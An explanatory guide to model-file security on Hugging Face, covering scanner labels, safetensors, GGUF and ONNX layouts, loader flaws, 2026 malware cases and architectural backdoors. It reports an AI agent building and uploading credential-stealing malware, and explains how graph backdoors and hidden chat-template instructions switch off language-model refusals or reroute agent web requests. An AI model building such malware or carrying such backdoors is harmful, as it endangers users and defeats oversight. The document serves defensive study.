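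### Reading Hugging Face's labels

Most users see a scanner's verdict in the form of a Hugging Face label. In Qin and colleagues' sample, all 21 files labelled "unsafe" were harmless. "Unsafe" was the rarest label, applied to only 0.24% of the labelled files, but its rarity doesn't make it strong evidence that a file is malicious.

The base rate makes this less surprising. If 1 file in 10,000 is malicious, the 8,859 labelled files should include about one malicious file. At that rate, even a label that wrongly marks only 0.24% of harmless files will produce about 24 false alarms for each true one. The label may still be right in some cases, especially outside popular repositories. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that some models Hugging Face marks as "dangerous" are harmless, while some malicious models aren't marked.

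The "Caution" label is far too common to be strong evidence that a file is malicious. Hugging Face does not define it on its pickle-scanning page, though it probably covers callables that are on neither of PickleScan's lists. The list of imports the site shows beside the file is a more useful guide. If the unfamiliar names belong to the library the model is supposed to use, the label adds little.

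A "safe" label also has limits, because Hugging Face says it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis and does not audit Python packages.

An "unsafe" label is a reason to find out which scanner flagged the file and for which callable. A flag for `getattr` in a YOLO model is much less concerning than one for a function that starts other programs.

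## Converting a model to safetensors, GGUF or ONNX

Converting a model replaces its pickle file, which a scanner only checks. Someone loads the model once, and a converter writes its weights (and, for ONNX, its graph) to a new file in a data-based format. The new file's layout has no place for pickle's instructions.

### The layout of a safetensors file

A safetensors file has three parts, according to *Crate safetensors*, the docs.rs documentation for the library that reads and writes the format. The first eight bytes contain a number, N. The next N bytes are a header of JSON text. The rest of the file is raw numbers.

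For the thermometer model, the header could look like this:

```
{"W1":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]},
"b1":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[16,24]},
"W2":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[1,2],"data_offsets":[24,32]},
"b2":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[1],"data_offsets":[32,36]}}
```

Each entry has a name, a number type (F32 means 32 bits, or four bytes), a shape, and the positions where the numbers begin and end, counted from the end of the header. Without the line breaks, this header takes 228 bytes, and the whole file takes 272:

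| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | The number 228 |
| 8–235 | The header |
| 236–271 | The nine weights, at four bytes each |

A language model's file has the same structure with more entries. A post on Zenn, a site for programmers, shows part of the 30,368-byte header of SmolLM-135M, a small language model. The first entry describes a matrix of 49,152 by 576 four-byte numbers that begins at offset 0 and ends at offset 113,246,208, which is 49,152 × 576 × 4.

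The loader has an error for entries whose shape, number type and positions don't agree. Its source code on docs.rs also defines errors for a header that is not valid JSON or is larger than about 100 megabytes. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) adds that the loader refuses a file if the tensors listed in its header don't fill it exactly, so nobody can append anything to the end.

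A publisher can put free text in the header, but Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* describes this text as purely informative, with no effect on how the tensors load. A publisher could also name a matrix `len`, but the loader would treat the name only as a label because it never looks names up in Python.

A safetensors file doesn't contain the model's computation graph. A library such as Hugging Face's Transformers supplies the graph, usually after reading the architecture's name and settings from a separate file, config.json. The vocabulary is also stored separately.

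### The layout of a GGUF file

GGUF puts more of this into one file. ggml's *gguf.md* gives the following order:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header | The letters "GGUF", the format version, and the number of tensors and metadata entries |
| Metadata | Named values, such as the architecture, the vocabulary and the chat template |
| Tensor list | The name, shape, number type and position of each tensor |
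| Padding | Zeros up to the next multiple of the alignment, normally 32 bytes |
| Tensor data | The weights |

A metadata value must have one of 13 types: ten kinds of number, booleans, strings, and arrays of these. None of these types represents a function or a Python object, so the metadata has no counterpart to pickle's import and REDUCE opcodes.

Every tensor must start at a multiple of the alignment. The thermometer model's four tensors take 16, 8, 8 and 4 bytes, but they would start at positions 0, 32, 64 and 96, with zeros in the gaps. The last one would end at byte 100 of the tensor data.

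The thermometer model would be useless in GGUF, though, because the format only works for models whose graph the runtime already has, and no runtime has this one. Converters also often round the weights to fewer bits to save memory (quantisation), so the new weights may differ slightly from the originals.

A GGUF file contains only data, except for the chat template, which is a small program stored as a string. The runtime executes it each time the user sends a message. The template can't import Python functions through the file format, but it can still do harm.

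### The layout of an ONNX file

An ONNX file is a protocol buffer, a binary format from Google in which a number in front of each field identifies it. The fields have no fixed byte positions. A program that wants the graph looks for field 7, and inside the graph it looks for field 1 to find the operations and field 5 to find the weights. These are the main fields, with the numbers that Mintlify's *ONNX format* lists:

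| Field | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `ir_version` | 1 | The version of the ONNX format |
| `opset_import` | 8 | The operator sets that the model uses, and their versions |
| `graph` | 7 | The computational graph, including the four fields below |
| `node` | 1, inside the graph | The operations |
| `initializer` | 5, inside the graph | The stored weights |
| `input` and `output` | 11 and 12, inside the graph | The names, types and shapes of what goes in and comes out |

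Each operation, or node, has the name of an operator, the names of its inputs and the names of its outputs. The thermometer model's graph could have these five nodes:

| Operator | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| MatMul | W1, x | a |
| Add | a, b1 | c |
| Relu | c | h |
| MatMul | W2, h | d |
| Add | d, b2 | y |

MatMul multiplies matrices, and Relu replaces negative numbers with zero. The names in the last two columns connect the nodes. For example, Relu's input, c, is the output of the first Add. ONNX requires every output name in a graph to be unique and forbids cycles, so a reader can trace any value back to the inputs and weights that produced it.

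An ONNX file, like a pickle file, therefore names code for another program to run. Python's pickle loader can look up those names in any module installed on the computer, while an ONNX runtime looks only in the operator sets it supports, which in effect serve as an allowlist. A publisher can define new functions inside the file, but only by combining other operators and functions.

These operators can't express every model. Digregorio and colleagues note that existing tools can't convert many of the models in scikit-learn.

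An ONNX file includes more of what a model needs to run than a safetensors or GGUF file does, but it isn't always complete. Large models often have their weights in separate files. The code that prepares the inputs, for example by splitting text into tokens, usually comes separately too.

### What "no code on loading" leaves out

People sometimes argue that because the new format cannot run code on loading, the converted model is safe. This argument needs three premises:

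1. Loading a file in the new format cannot run code.
2. The user runs nothing else from the same publisher.
3. A model can do harm only by running code.

Safetensors, GGUF and ONNX files are laid out so that a model can be loaded without running code from the file, provided the loader follows the format correctly. Whether the user runs any other code depends on the rest of the repository. A model in any of these formats can still do harm without malicious code, because it can contain a backdoor.

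### Flaws in ONNX's loader

When an ONNX model keeps its weights in separate files, the main file contains a path to each one. The loader must ensure these paths stay inside the model's folder. Otherwise, a model could make the loader open any file the user can read.

In April 2026, two advisories disclosed ways around this check. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34447* (2026), the function that checks the path rejected empty and absolute paths, but a path could still lead to a symbolic link, a disk entry that redirects to another file, possibly outside the folder. OSV's *CVE-2026-34447* (2026) rates the flaw medium, at 5.5 out of 10. The other flaw involved hard links, which give an existing file a second name. OSV's *CVE-2026-34446* (2026) explains that `onnx.load` checked for symbolic links but missed hard links because they look like ordinary files.

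GitHub's *GHSA-CMW6-HCPP-C6JP* (2026), the original advisory for the hard-link flaw, says that a single malicious model is enough to steal secrets silently. This seems to skip a step, because the flaw makes the loader read a private file as if it contained weights, which puts the contents in memory on the user's own computer. The attacker still has to get them out, for instance by waiting for the user to save the model and share it. Neither flaw lets the file run code, so the claim about code execution still held, but the loader exposed private data.

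A third flaw affects people who convert models, because it occurs when ONNX saves weights to a separate file. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-49114* (2026), an attacker who could write to the output folder could place a symbolic link there, which would make the save add data to another of the user's files. A stranger on a hub normally lacks that access, but a malicious pickle that runs during the conversion might have it.

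Version 1.21.0 of the onnx Python package fixed all three. The package is separate from ONNX Runtime, which many people use to run ONNX models, so updating only the runtime doesn't fix them.

### Operators that do more than arithmetic

ONNX lets publishers use operators outside the standard sets. The model file contains only the name and version of the extra operator set, so the code has to come from somewhere else. With ONNX Runtime, the code is usually in a compiled library that the user's program loads before the model.

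A library like this can do anything the user can do. If a publisher offers one with a model, installing it is no safer than running any other program from a stranger. Without the library, the runtime rejects the model.

The user can find out in advance whether an ONNX file needs an extra library by opening it in a viewer such as Netron and looking at the `opset_import` field. An unfamiliar name there isn't always a bad sign, because ONNX Runtime includes some non-standard operators under the name `com.microsoft`, and these need no extra library.

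In TensorFlow, the choice of operators matters as much as the file layout. A SavedModel is much like an ONNX file, a protocol buffer containing a graph and weights. But TensorFlow has operators that read and write files, which programs can use to fetch training data or save results. Zhu and colleagues used an attack called TensorAbuse to show that a model can misuse TensorFlow's functions to access files and the network. Citing this work, Digregorio and colleagues note that the misuse happens during inference.

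ONNX's standard operators include no equivalent. The specification defines a model for inference as a function whose output depends only on its input, apart from any random numbers it draws. An operator that read a file would break this rule, because the file could change between runs. Converting a pickle file to ONNX therefore removes a risk that converting it to a SavedModel would leave.

### Why a backdoor survives conversion

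A converted model can be dangerous even with a perfect loader and only standard operators, because a converter is meant to produce a model that gives the same outputs as the original. The backdoored thermometer model, for example, doesn't sound the alarm when the first reading is exactly 17.31 degrees, and a correct converter would preserve that behavior.

Whether a backdoor survives conversion depends on where it is. All three formats store the weights, so a backdoor in the weights carries over to any of them. Quantisation may damage a delicate backdoor by rounding the weights, but conversion does not include a check for backdoors.

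Converting a model to ONNX preserves a backdoor in its computation graph, because ONNX files store the graph. Safetensors and GGUF files don't, so the graph has to come from elsewhere. An official library or runtime will supply one without the backdoor, but Python code from the model's publisher can reintroduce it.

*ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) demonstrated a graph backdoor in ONNX versions of two language models, Phi-3 and Llama 3.2. A trigger phrase made the models answer many harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. The backdoor required no retraining, weight changes or malicious code.

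ONNX has a tool that checks whether a file follows the specification, but a backdoored model can pass this check. Schulz and colleagues point out that the format has no built-in check for changes to the graph. To notice a change, the user has to read the graph or have something to compare it with.

### What else is in the repository

Conversion produces one new file and leaves the rest of the repository unchanged. If the old pickle file is still there, a setting or an old library version may cause a program to load it instead of the new one. The two files may also contain different models, so a test of one doesn't apply to the other. The simplest precaution is to download only the converted file and the settings it needs.

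Python scripts are a bigger problem. If Transformers lacks a model's architecture, the publisher can supply it as Python files in the repository and refer to them in config.json. The library runs these files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) points out that the files run before the library reads any weights. With that setting, a repository whose weights are all in safetensors can still run arbitrary code on the user's computer.

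Leaving the setting off is the right default, but flaws in the Diffusers library bypassed it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, one variant skipped the check when the model was already on the user's disk, so downloading a repository first and loading it later gave no protection. Zafran Security, which found the flaws, also reported a similar one in Transformers. Checking a repository for Python files and deleting any the model doesn't need is therefore worthwhile even with the setting off.

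If a model does need its own code, the user has to read that code before running it. ThreatRoundup also recommends pinning the download to one version of the repository. Otherwise, the publisher could replace the code after the user has read it.

### Chat templates

A language model reads a single stretch of text, so before each reply the runtime uses a chat template to combine the user's messages, the model's earlier answers and any standing instructions, with markers between them. The template is written in Jinja, a small language for filling in text, and GGUF stores it under the name `tokenizer.chat_template`. Düzgün notes that other formats have templates too. Safetensors and PyTorch models normally keep theirs outside the weights file, for instance in `chat_template.jinja` or `tokenizer_config.json`.

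Jinja supports conditions, so a template can treat some messages differently. For example, it could add the instruction "Answer in French" whenever a message mentions Paris. The user would see their own question and a French answer, but not the instruction. For the user, this works like a backdoor, but checking the weights or the graph would find nothing because neither has been changed.

Pillar Security showed in July 2025 that GGUF templates can contain hidden instructions. Düzgün reports that in 2026 Fogel and colleagues tested the attack, including templates that wait for a trigger phrase, on 18 models and four runtimes.

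A template can also attack the computer directly if the program running it gives it access to Python. Runtimes written in C++, such as llama.cpp, don't use Python to process templates, and Transformers runs them in a sandbox. ThreatRoundup warns that some servers use ordinary Jinja without a sandbox.

Most templates are short enough to read in a few minutes. A normal one arranges messages and adds markers. Some also describe tools the model may use, or include a general instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant". Commands, web addresses and conditions that check for particular words in the user's message are reasons to reject the file. If the model is based on a well-known one, the user can also compare its template with the original publisher's.

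### Three cases from 2026

In May, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The repository imitated Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI had released the month before to detect and remove personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) says the repository's description was almost identical to OpenAI's, but told users to run a script from the repository.

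The script printed fake training output to look like a real loader. It then fetched a command from a public website and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, this installed a program that stole browser passwords, cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the attempt failed without any visible error. Since the command was on a website, the attacker could change it without editing the repository.

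The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with a nearly identical script. Five of them had "GGUF" in their names, but a model's format doesn't determine whether the script that comes with it is safe.

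On 24 November, JFrog reported a case that used several of these routes at once. According to ThreatRoundup, a new account published a fake Llama model that contained credential-stealing code instead of weights. Python files named in config.json would run the code if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`. Two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template was written to break out of Jinja's sandbox. The code collected passwords and access keys from the computer's settings and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A firewall that allows all traffic to Hugging Face would not have stopped the upload, so ThreatRoundup advises letting servers download from the site but not upload to it.

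JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built and uploaded the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and leaked its API key and database password. JFrog doesn't know who was directing the agent.

Five hours later, the same account published a second model under a new name. It had no weights, so there was no pickle file to scan, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The site disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

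The third case involved GGUF files. On 26 November, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the security site Malspark and found five malicious GGUF models from two attackers. The models had 2,428 downloads by the next day. The number of victims may be lower than the "more than 2,400" in the article's title, because one person can download a model several times and not everybody who downloads a model uses it.

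One attacker, timdedid, used only the chat template. When the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. This works if the model is acting as an agent that can execute commands.

The other attacker, Mir2k, had published two models with a Windows program hidden after the last tensor. The program gives an attacker remote control of the computer. A GGUF loader reads only the parts of the file that the tensor list points to, so the hidden program does nothing by itself. On 26 November, Mir2k changed both chat templates so that the models would begin each answer with a command for the user to run. That command extracted the program from the model file and started it.

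One of the two files had about half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that checked only the end of the file would miss it. In the other, the program was compressed, so it no longer matched the patterns antivirus tools look for.

Five repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. This rate isn't comparable with the earlier, much higher estimates for malicious models on Hugging Face, because many of the repositories contain no GGUF file and the count leaves out malicious pickle files and scripts.

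None of the three attacks depended on the model's weights, so converting the weights would have done little.

| Check | Fake Privacy Filter | Models reported by JFrog | Malicious GGUF models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the publisher's name | Would have exposed the copy | Little help, beyond showing a new account | Little help |
| Reading the scripts | Would have shown the hidden download | Would have shown the theft | No scripts involved |
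| Leaving `trust_remote_code` off | No help, since users started the script themselves | Would have blocked the Python files | No effect |
| Using `weights_only` | No effect | Would have blocked the two pickle files | No effect |
| Converting the model | No effect | Would have removed the pickle files from the first model; the second had nothing to convert | Would have dropped the hidden program, but probably kept the template |
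| Reading the chat template | No effect | Would have shown the attempted escape in the first model | Would have shown the added instructions, for Mir2k only after the change |
| Comparing the file's length with its tensor list | No effect | No effect | Would have exposed both hidden programs |
| Working without a network connection | Would have kept the malware from arriving | Would have kept the stolen data from leaving | Would have stopped timdedid's download, but not Mir2k's program from starting |

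If the thermometer model were a GGUF file, its tensor data would end at byte 100, or at byte 128 if the converter filled the last block with zeros. Anything beyond that would be suspicious. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, compares the expected and actual lengths without running anything in the file, and can also write a clean copy with the same weights.

Mir2k's late change shows the value of keeping a vetted copy. Someone who had read the template a week earlier would have found nothing wrong with it. Their copy would still have contained the hidden program, but no instruction to start it. If they had downloaded the model again, they would have got the new template, which contained that instruction.

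### Where to do the conversion

Converting a pickle file means loading it, so someone who converts a suspicious one on their normal computer has already taken the risk they wanted to avoid.

A safetensors converter can often load the original file with `weights_only`, because it needs only the tensors. If the restricted loader refuses the file, the conversion should run in a virtual machine with no network connection, as with any other refused model.

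Converting a model to ONNX usually requires more than loading its weights. PyTorch's converter needs the whole model in memory, including its graph, and typically traces the model running on a sample input. Any Python classes that define the model also have to run. If those classes come from the publisher rather than an official library, the conversion should run in isolation, even when the weights load with `weights_only`.

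Only the new file should leave the isolated environment, and it needs its own check. Malicious code that ran during the conversion could have written any file under the name model.safetensors, including another pickle. Opening the file with the safetensors loader rules this out, because the loader rejects files that don't match the safetensors layout. An ONNX file should pass ONNX's validation tool and contain no unexpected operator sets. For a GGUF file, the user still has to compare the length and read the chat template.

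## How a backdoor works inside an ONNX graph

The graph backdoor that an ONNX file can carry is a small extra calculation beside the model's own. It has three parts:

- The detector examines the input, or something the model has computed from it, and produces a number that shows whether the trigger is present.
- The path carries that number to a later point in the graph.
- The switch lets the model's normal result through or replaces it with one that the attacker chose.

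In the thermometer model, the detector could compare the first reading with 17.31, and the switch could replace $y$ with −1, which would keep the alarm silent. The nine weights would stay the same.

### The arithmetic of the switch

Suppose a security camera's model gives each picture two scores, one for "person" and one for "nobody", and reports whichever is higher. For a certain picture, the clean model's scores are $s = (2.0, 0.5)$, so it reports a person. In the backdoored version, the detector's value $t$ is 1 if the picture contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The graph then computes:

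$$\text{output} = (1-t)\,s + t\,(0, 9)$$

| | No trigger ($t = 0$) | Trigger ($t = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| $(1-t)\,s$ | (2.0, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| $t\,(0, 9)$ | (0, 0) | (0, 9) |
| Output | (2.0, 0.5) | (0, 9) |
| Answer | Person | Nobody |

Without the trigger, the output is exactly $s$, so the backdoored model gives each picture the same scores as the clean one. If the clean model gets 7,677 out of 10,000 test pictures right, the backdoored one gets the same 7,677 right. An accuracy test can reveal the backdoor only if a test picture contains the trigger. If the trigger is an exact colour in each of four pixels, and each pixel can have any of 16.8 million colours, a picture made of random pixels has about a 1 in 8 × 10²⁸ chance of containing it. Real pictures aren't random, and a plain red corner is more likely than that, but nobody would find an unknown trigger by adding more test pictures.

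Retraining doesn't remove the backdoor either. It changes the weights that produce $s$, so the scores for this picture might become (3.0, 0.2). With the trigger present, the output is still (0, 9), because the second term contains no trainable weights.

Even training on pictures that contain the trigger, labeled with the correct answer, would not repair the model. Training adjusts each weight according to how much the output changes when the weight changes. The weights affect the output only through $s$, and a change in $s$ changes the output by $(1 - t)$ times as much. When $t$ is 1, changing the weights does not change the output, so training has no basis for adjusting them.

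The detector has to be precise, though. If $t$ is 0.1 for an ordinary picture, the output is (1.8, 1.35), which is still "person" but by a much smaller margin. At 0.2 the output is (1.6, 2.2), and the model gives the wrong answer without any trigger. For this picture the answer flips once $t$ exceeds 1/7. An imprecise detector therefore lowers the model's accuracy, which might make somebody suspicious.

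The switch takes one subtraction, two multiplications and an addition, and a detector can consist of similar operations. These are all standard ONNX operators that ordinary models use, so a scanner looking for malicious code finds none. ONNX also has an If operator, which runs one of two branches, but the formula above makes the same choice without it, so searching a file for If operators can miss a backdoor.

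### Surviving retraining from scratch

A user can remove a backdoor in a model's weights by retraining the same architecture from scratch. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a backdoor in the architecture itself survives this retraining.

One backdoor added a direct connection from the input picture to a late layer of an image classifier. On this connection was a detector for a checkerboard of three by three pixels. The detector gave a large number where very light and very dark pixels lay close together and a small number elsewhere, and the graph added the result to the model's internal values. A checkerboard in the corner of a picture produced numbers large enough to outweigh those values, so the classifier's answer had little to do with the rest of the picture.

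The connection had to start at the input image, because the attacker can't predict what a checkerboard will look like after it passes through several layers with unknown weights.

The researchers compared this design with two weight backdoors on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. An attacker creates the first, BadNets, by tampering with the training data, and the second by editing the weights by hand.

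| Model | Accuracy on normal pictures | Accuracy on pictures with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets (weights) | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Hand-edited (weights) | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Checkerboard detector (graph) | 80.2% | 10.0% |

Each row shows the best of 50 trained models, which is fair because an attacker can also choose the best one. If the victim uses the model unchanged, the graph backdoor has no real advantage over BadNets.

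The difference appears when the victim retrains the model. In one experiment, the attacker published a classifier for German traffic signs, and the victim fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a smaller set of Belgian ones. The hand-edited backdoor disappeared after one pass through the new data and BadNets faded gradually, but the graph backdoor kept working. In another experiment, the victim discarded all the weights and trained the architecture from scratch to recognise 12 celebrities. The weight backdoors had no effect, but the graph backdoor still reduced accuracy to that of guessing, and one retrained model identified every face with a checkerboard as Will Smith.

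This design could only make the answer wrong, so the attacker could not have chosen a particular answer such as Will Smith. It also slightly reduced accuracy on normal pictures. Because it added to the model's internal values instead of replacing the output, later layers could in principle learn to cancel it if the detector fired by accident during training. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also used a program to search for backdoored architectures, and training removed nearly all of the resulting backdoors within a few passes through the data. The exceptions had triggers that can't occur in a real picture, such as negative pixel values.

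### Detectors for any trigger

Two years later, Langford, Shumailov and colleagues removed most of these limits in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (2024). They showed how to use standard operators, with no learned weights, to build a detector for any pattern the attacker chooses. The operators act as the "and", "or" and "not" gates of digital circuits, so the result can be exactly 0 or 1. One of their constructions multiplies the model's output by zero when the trigger appears, much like the $(1 - t)$ in the camera example, and they prove that retraining cannot disable it. They add that the original checkerboard design used operations that ONNX doesn't support.

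Langford and colleagues assume a fairly careful victim. The attacker supplies only the architecture, and the victim trains it on their own data, checks its accuracy, converts it to ONNX and runs it in a sandbox. Their example is a system that reads number plates on a private road. A frequent driver who wants to avoid detection publishes a model that reports the wrong number whenever a certain sticker is next to the plate. The system's owner trains the model further on local pictures, and it works well for everybody else.

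The researchers classify graph backdoors by three choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How the graph detects the trigger | With operators alone, or with the help of stored constants |
| How the signal reaches the point where it takes effect | On a separate path, through the model's normal layers, or on a path that repeatedly leaves and rejoins them |
| What the signal does | Produces a particular wrong answer, or just spoils the answer |

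This makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 types. The camera example has a separate path and produces a particular wrong answer. A separate path is simple to build but is easy to spot in a drawing of the graph. A path that leaves and rejoins the normal layers needs several detectors working together, which makes it harder to build and potentially very hard to find.

Langford and colleagues built all 12 types into ResNet18, a common image classifier, and trained the models on CIFAR-10. Every type worked on every picture with the trigger, and none reduced accuracy on normal ones. When they trained a clean model and a backdoored one from the same random starting point, the final weights were identical to the last bit, as expected from the arithmetic, since $t$ was 0 throughout training. Comparing a model's weights with those of a clean copy therefore can't reveal a graph backdoor.

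Running time was the only sign of a backdoor in these tests. Eleven of the types slowed the model by 3.5% to 8%, which a user would hardly notice without timing a clean copy for comparison. The remaining type made the model take about 115 times as long. It sends its signal through the model's normal layers, so it first has to turn the picture into something those layers will classify as the attacker's chosen category.

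An attacker can also add the detector after training. The researchers put trained ResNet18 weights, with an accuracy of 92.96%, into several backdoored architectures. Precise detectors did not reduce accuracy. A detector that averaged 0.1 when it should have output 0 lowered accuracy to 90.76% in the worst case.

A denylist of suspicious operator combinations would have the same weakness as a denylist of Python functions. Langford and colleagues found 1,067 exact ways to build a single type of logic gate using only four operations, and another 7,709 that almost worked.

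### ShadowLogic and its successors

Both academic teams mainly studied small image classifiers. In October 2024 HiddenLayer described ShadowLogic, its name for backdoors added to the graph of a finished model, and demonstrated them on larger, more widely used models. A ResNet classifier labeled every dog, hammer and parachute the company tried as a tench, a kind of fish, when the image had a red square in the corner. A version of YOLO stopped reporting a person whenever a cup was also in view, so the trigger could be a physical object. The small language model Phi-3 replied with a fixed sentence after a trigger word.

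Another ResNet model classified every German shepherd as a Pomeranian. The model's own correct answer triggered the backdoor, so the attacker didn't have to alter the picture. But anyone who tested the model on a few labelled German shepherds would discover it. Testers can likewise come across any other trigger that occurs in ordinary use.

In a 2025 paper, Schulz and colleagues used AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, to measure how well a graph backdoor could switch off a language model's refusals.

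| Model | Attack success before | Attack success with the backdoor and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 0% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 70% |

The backdoor slowed the models by 1.2%, or about 5 milliseconds on a 400-millisecond response, and their normal answers looked unchanged. The researchers also disguised the switch as ordinary arithmetic.

This backdoor changes values inside the model instead of replacing the output with a fixed one. The model's own weights still produce the answer, so the success rate is below 100%.

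The backdoor activates only when somebody types the trigger phrase, which limits who is at risk. A person who runs the model privately and writes all the prompts is unlikely to type it by accident. A company that offers the model as a public chatbot is more exposed, because the attacker can visit the site and type the phrase.

*Agentic ShadowLogic* (Divyanshu, 2026) describes a variant that needs no trigger phrase. It affects Phi-4 when the model works as an agent with web access. Whenever the model requests a web page, the backdoor changes the address so that the request goes through the attacker's server, which records it and passes it on. The user still gets the right page, so nothing looks unusual, but anyone who logs the addresses the agent actually contacts can spot the backdoor.

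Some graph backdoors harm users who never supplied the trigger. A server often processes several people's requests together in a batch, with each person's data in a separate row. A normal graph keeps these rows apart. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) built ONNX language models that copy data between rows when an attacker's request contains the trigger. The attacker can receive another user's answer or replace it. Both attacks work every time the trigger activates the backdoor, because they only copy data. A subtler version steers the other user's answer in a chosen direction, which works often but not always. It can also make the model repeat that user's question, revealing what they asked. These attacks mainly concern shared servers, since a person running a model alone has no other users'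 data in the batch.

The newest work extends the idea to models that handle both pictures and text. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) covers backdoors in the code of two such models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP.

### Do these backdoors persist?

HiddenLayer said in a 2024 post that ShadowLogic backdoors persist through fine-tuning, but it reported no test of this. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, says that ShadowLogic survived full retraining on ImageNet, a large image dataset, but HiddenLayer's post describes no such experiment.

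In *Persistent Backdoors*, published by HiddenLayer in August 2025, Ring and Divyanshu trained a small image classifier with three convolutional layers to decide whether a photograph shows a person. They added a graph backdoor to its PyTorch code, with a red square as the trigger and "not a person" as the attacker's answer. For comparison, they gave the same classifier a weight backdoor by adding the square to 30% of the training photographs of people and labelling those photographs "not a person". They then fine-tuned both versions briefly on clean data.

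| Model | Accuracy on normal pictures | Attacker's answer on pictures with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| Graph backdoor | 76.77% | 100% |
| Graph backdoor after fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
| Weight backdoor | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| Weight backdoor after fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

Ring and Divyanshu's figures suggest that fine-tuning removed the weight backdoor. After fine-tuning, the model gave the attacker's answer for 35.68% of the pictures with the trigger, about the same as the clean model's 36.16%, which presumably came from ordinary mistakes. Ring and Divyanshu say only that fine-tuning more than halved the backdoor's effectiveness and that longer training would weaken it further.

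The experiment covered only one model, one trigger and one short round of fine-tuning on the same task. The weight backdoor was crude and lowered accuracy by more than nine percentage points, so it is a weak baseline. HiddenLayer sells model security, and its post ends by recommending its own scanner. But for a backdoor that overwrites the output, the finding follows from the arithmetic and agrees with the two academic studies, so it doesn't depend on trusting HiddenLayer.

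The claim that the backdoor survives fine-tuning is still untested for language models. Schulz and colleagues say they did not try fine-tuning and consider persistence only plausible, citing the experiment on the small classifier. The backdoor may not survive because it changes internal values by amounts calculated from the model's original weights. Fine-tuning would not change the detector, but if it changed the weights a lot, the same adjustment might no longer switch off the refusals.

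There is better evidence that a backdoor survives conversion, at least between formats that store the graph. Ring and Divyanshu converted their classifier from PyTorch to ONNX and then to TensorRT, NVIDIA's format for fast inference, and the backdoor still worked. This is expected, because a correct converter preserves the model's behavior.

The backdoor disappears if someone exports only the weights and rebuilds the graph from trusted code. In the camera example, the official code would compute only $s$, because it has no detector or second term.

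Fine-tuning can also remove a backdoor if it replaces part of the graph. People who adapt a classifier to new categories often replace its last layer with a new one. This would also remove a switch that comes after the last layer, like the one in the camera example, but not the checkerboard design, which takes effect earlier. HiddenLayer's statement that a hijacked model can trigger the attacker's behaviour "in any downstream application" is too broad, because whether the backdoor remains depends on where the switch is and which parts of the graph the user keeps.

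A conversion that rounds numbers can change the trigger. If someone converts the thermometer model to 16-bit numbers, 17.31 becomes 17.3125, the nearest available value. If the reading and the detector's stored number are both rounded this way, they still match, but a reading of 17.32 also becomes 17.3125 and now silences the alarm. If only the reading is rounded, the two never match and the backdoor no longer works.

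Developers usually train a model in PyTorch and convert it to ONNX at the end, so someone who downloads an ONNX file will typically run it without fine-tuning it. A backdoor in the file is a risk to them even if more training would remove it.

Converting a model can also introduce a backdoor. The ImpNet paper describes an attack in which a compromised compiler, the program that prepares a model for particular hardware, inserts a hidden detector into a clean model. Inspecting the original model would not reveal the backdoor. Anyone who converts a model therefore needs a trustworthy converter as well as a trustworthy source.

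### How graph and weight backdoors differ

| | Graph backdoor | Weight backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In added operations, sometimes with a few constants | In the learned numbers |
| What the attacker has to do | Edit the architecture or the finished graph | Tamper with the training, or edit the weights |
| Effect of fine-tuning on clean data | Often none | Often weakens or removes it, but not reliably |
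| Effect of retraining from scratch | None, if the detector and switch have no trainable weights | Removes it, if the new training data are clean |
| Effect of rebuilding the graph from trusted code | Removes it | None |
| Formats that can carry it | ONNX, TensorFlow SavedModel and others that store the graph | All formats that store weights, including ONNX, safetensors and GGUF |

An ONNX file can carry both kinds at once, and removing one does nothing about the other.

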